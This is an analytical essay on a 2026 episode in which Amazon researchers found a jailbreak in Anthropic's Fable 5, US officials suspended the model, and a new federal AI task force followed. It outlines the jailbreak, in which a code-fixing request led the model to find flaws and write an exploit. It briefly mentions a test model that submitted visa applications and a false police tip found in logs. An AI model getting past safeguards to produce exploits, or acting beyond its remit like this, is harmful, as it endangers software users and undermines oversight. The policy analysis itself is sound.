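Four months after that vote, the American government did act on evidence about AI, and it acted quickly. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations. They are the same model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against use in hacking. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, barred all foreign nationals from using either one, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody.

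Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, traced how the warning reached the government. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, while testing Fable 5. Amazon told Anthropic. Then on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies. By ten o'clock the next evening Anthropic's two models were offline.

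According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning. Nobody has published what those five knew. As Anthropic understood it, the government had seen one potential jailbreak, so the later callers may have been passing on Amazon's news. Six calls based on one finding provide little more evidence than one call, though they would have sounded like more to the people who answered.

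| Who had evidence | What they had | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| US government testers, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers | Weeks of attempts to break Fable 5's safeguards before release, without finding a universal jailbreak | The government did not object to the release, according to a source close to Anthropic |
| The National Security Agency | Concern about who had access to Mythos, before Fable 5 came out | It reportedly pressed for emergency controls |
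| Amazon's researchers | A method that got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting one | Controls the day after Jassy's call |
| At least five other companies | Unpublished | They called officials before the order |
| The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American testing institute | Tests of the old safeguards and the improved ones | It agreed that both were very strong, Anthropic says, and the controls ended on 30 June |

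The warning therefore did not come from a central body. The American and British institutes had both worked on Fable 5 beforehand, and their findings pointed the other way. Digital Today, a Korean technology site, relays a Politico report that senior White House officials held an emergency meeting after Jassy raised the finding. Neither Herrera and Nolan nor Axios describes the Commerce Department's own testing center as having any part in the decision. Two days earlier, Hsiao (2026) had reported in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration had told a testing body linked to the department to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do.

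According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Lutnick's letter to the company contained no details of the danger, and officials had described the jailbreak to it only verbally. The jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

### Was it a false alarm?

Anthropic thought so. It repeated Amazon's test on other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws. All eight of the models it named could write code that exploited one of the flaws, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response was far out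 of proportion. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions in an open letter, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. They also wanted an open and scientific process for judging such risks in future.

The officials had a case too. One told Axios that they did not regard other companies' models as national security threats, because none surpassed the level that Mythos had set. On that view, it hardly matters that weaker models can produce the same results. If one method gets past Fable 5's safeguards, another might reach the much more dangerous abilities behind them. Anthropic replied that Amazon's method had exposed none of those abilities. These statements can both be true, and the two sides disagree about how worrying a limited bypass of the safeguards is.

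The warning also deserved some weight because it came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a ban. However, Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether Jassy expected a ban.

The administration also had motives unrelated to Amazon's test. In the spring it had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that about 50 more had it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had cut off a global telecommunications company soon after the government asked. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, summarising the Washington Post, describes the jailbreak as the last straw. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese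 access* also connects the order to fears that China had gained access to the model. Officials told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the president's recent order on AI and cybersecurity. Anthropic and the administration had also been quarrelling for months over military uses of Claude.

The officials were receptive in Dahl's sense. They already distrusted the company, and they received a precise report from someone whose call they would take. That combination led them to act within about a day, which no panel has achieved. It also made them ready to believe the warning before anyone had compared Fable 5 with an ordinary model.

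### What a quick test is worth

The comparison Anthropic ran afterwards was simple. If a trusted tester had run it first, the government could have either left Fable 5 on sale or switched it off while waiting for the result. A short calculation shows what that choice depends on.

Let *p* be the chance that the warning is right, *h* the harm done on each day that a dangerous model stays available, and *c* the cost of each day that a harmless one is unavailable. Let the test take *t* days, and let a model that the government withdraws by mistake stay off for *D* days. Assume that the test gives the right answer. Switching the model off at once is then the better choice if

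*p* × *h* × *t* > (1 − *p*) × *c* × *D*

Suppose that one such warning in ten is right and the test takes two days. If the government restores a harmless model as soon as the test is finished, *D* is 2, and switching off before testing is better whenever a day of danger would do more than nine times as much harm as a day without the model. In June the models stayed off for 18 days. If *D* is 18, switching off before testing is better only if a day of danger would do more than 81 times as much harm.

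A trusted and rapid test therefore lets a government act on weaker evidence, because the government's mistakes do less harm. People usually expect a central body to provide early warning, but in this case such a test would have been more useful. However, part of the 18 days was spent negotiating and building a new safeguard, and a faster test might not have shortened that part. The warning was also about a possible general weakness in Fable 5, and two days of testing could not rule out every other jailbreak.

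The argument dragged on partly because nobody had agreed what makes a jailbreak serious. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since begun drafting a standard, and Anthropic's first version scores a jailbreak on four questions. Amazon's finding gets a mixed result. The judgements in the last column are rough and based on Anthropic's description of the method.

| Criterion | What it measures | Amazon's finding |
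|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools | Low, since weaker models did the same |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it helps with | Low, since it worked on one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn into an attack | Unclear, since the request was simple but the flaws were minor and already known |
| Discoverability | How easily somebody else could find it | Probably high, since it was an ordinary request to fix code |

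A company can stress the first two rows of the scale while a worried official stresses the last. The scale is useful only if someone decides in advance how to combine the rows, and whoever does so should not work for a company that sells the models. A government testing institute is the obvious candidate.

The standard that did emerge was informal. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government more early access to powerful models and their safeguards, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners. One person told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". Tucker and colleagues objected that the government had imposed and then reversed the suspension at its own discretion, without any process set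 out in law. Anthropic made the same complaint and said it wanted government to be able to block unsafe releases under a clear statute.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October President Trump created a body that might do this work more regularly. He named it the Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the force. Congress created his post to combine the intelligence agencies' reports, but gave it limited power over the agencies.

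According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026), the force's other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The force follows a voluntary safety accord that Trump announced with AI companies a few days earlier.

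The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day limit that ends on 12 February 2027. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that its first decision was to commission a risk report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". The list does not include jobs or the effects of chatbots on vulnerable people.

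According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael will build a system for AI companies to report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems to the government. The force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but no new laws or rules were discussed at the first meeting. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) describes an approach that relies on existing law to make companies behave responsibly.

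On paper, this body comes closer than any other AI body to what the 9/11 Commission wanted for terrorism. It has a chairman with access to secrets, a forthcoming synthesis of the evidence, a planned flow of incident reports, a direct line to the president, and a deadline. It combines evidence synthesis with something close to fusion.

Companies may be reluctant to report accidents to the force, because doing so also tells the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, whose agency can take them to court. American aviation dealt with the same problem in the 1970s by having NASA, rather than the regulator that could punish pilots, collect their confidential reports of near misses. The force has threatened companies that report late. That threat will work on accidents the government would have found out about anyway, but less well on those only the company knows of, such as the false police tip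 that went unnoticed in Anthropic's own logs for ten weeks.

### Closeness to power

The June episode is a good argument for closeness to decision-makers. Jassy needed no panel or published assessment because he was already on the telephone to the White House. By contrast, the American government has turned away from both international bodies that assess AI. A body chaired by one of the president's own officials is harder for him to dismiss as foreign interference.

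The risk is that the people closest to the president have the most to lose by contradicting him. Clayton can be dismissed at any time. When Trump announced the force, he wrote that it would both protect Americans' interests and ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". An assessor with both jobs has a reason to play down a danger if the remedy would slow American companies, and to play up one that comes from a company out of favour. In 2002 the CIA, which was close to the president, put its own theory of Iraq's aluminium tubes ahead of the Energy Department's without needing to be ordered to.

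Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether officials act on the advice they receive. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among the officials who dealt with Anthropic in June, and he now runs the force's working group on the accord with Clayton. His office refused to release documents about the government's testing framework, according to The Information. If the risk report also stays secret, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the advisers wrote something alarming that the White House ignored.

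Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, worries about a different kind of capture. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Nguyen expects Clayton to let the companies in the accord form a body that regulates its own members. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees a similar body for stockbrokers. Nguyen doubts that anybody would trust AI companies to define safety and then judge their own compliance. Nguyen proposes giving seats to hospitals and banks that use AI, government laboratories and public-interest groups, and letting them complain publicly or go to a government overseer when the companies ignore them. Allies such as Britain's AI Security Institute would also have a place to give their views.

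America's allies have reason to want an assessment from a body that doesn't answer only to the American president. The June order cut off their citizens along with America's adversaries, and Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that British researchers had been studying the model when a foreign government switched it off (reported by Bracy). If the body answered only to the president, London or Paris would treat its assessment as one more piece of evidence, and would still need the UN panel, the Safety Report or a laboratory of their own to check it against.

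Separating the jobs could keep some of both advantages. The scientific advisers could write the risk report, publish it with their disagreements and leave the policy to the force, while Clayton took the secret part to the president. This is roughly how an intelligence estimate is supposed to work, with a public text added. Nothing announced so far requires this arrangement or rules it out.

The reporting system has a simpler gap. Nguyen lists six companies as committed to the accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI), and Amazon is not among them. If Michael's system takes reports only from those six, the next researcher outside those companies who finds a jailbreak in someone else's model will again have to rely on a chief executive who happens to be on a call with the White House.
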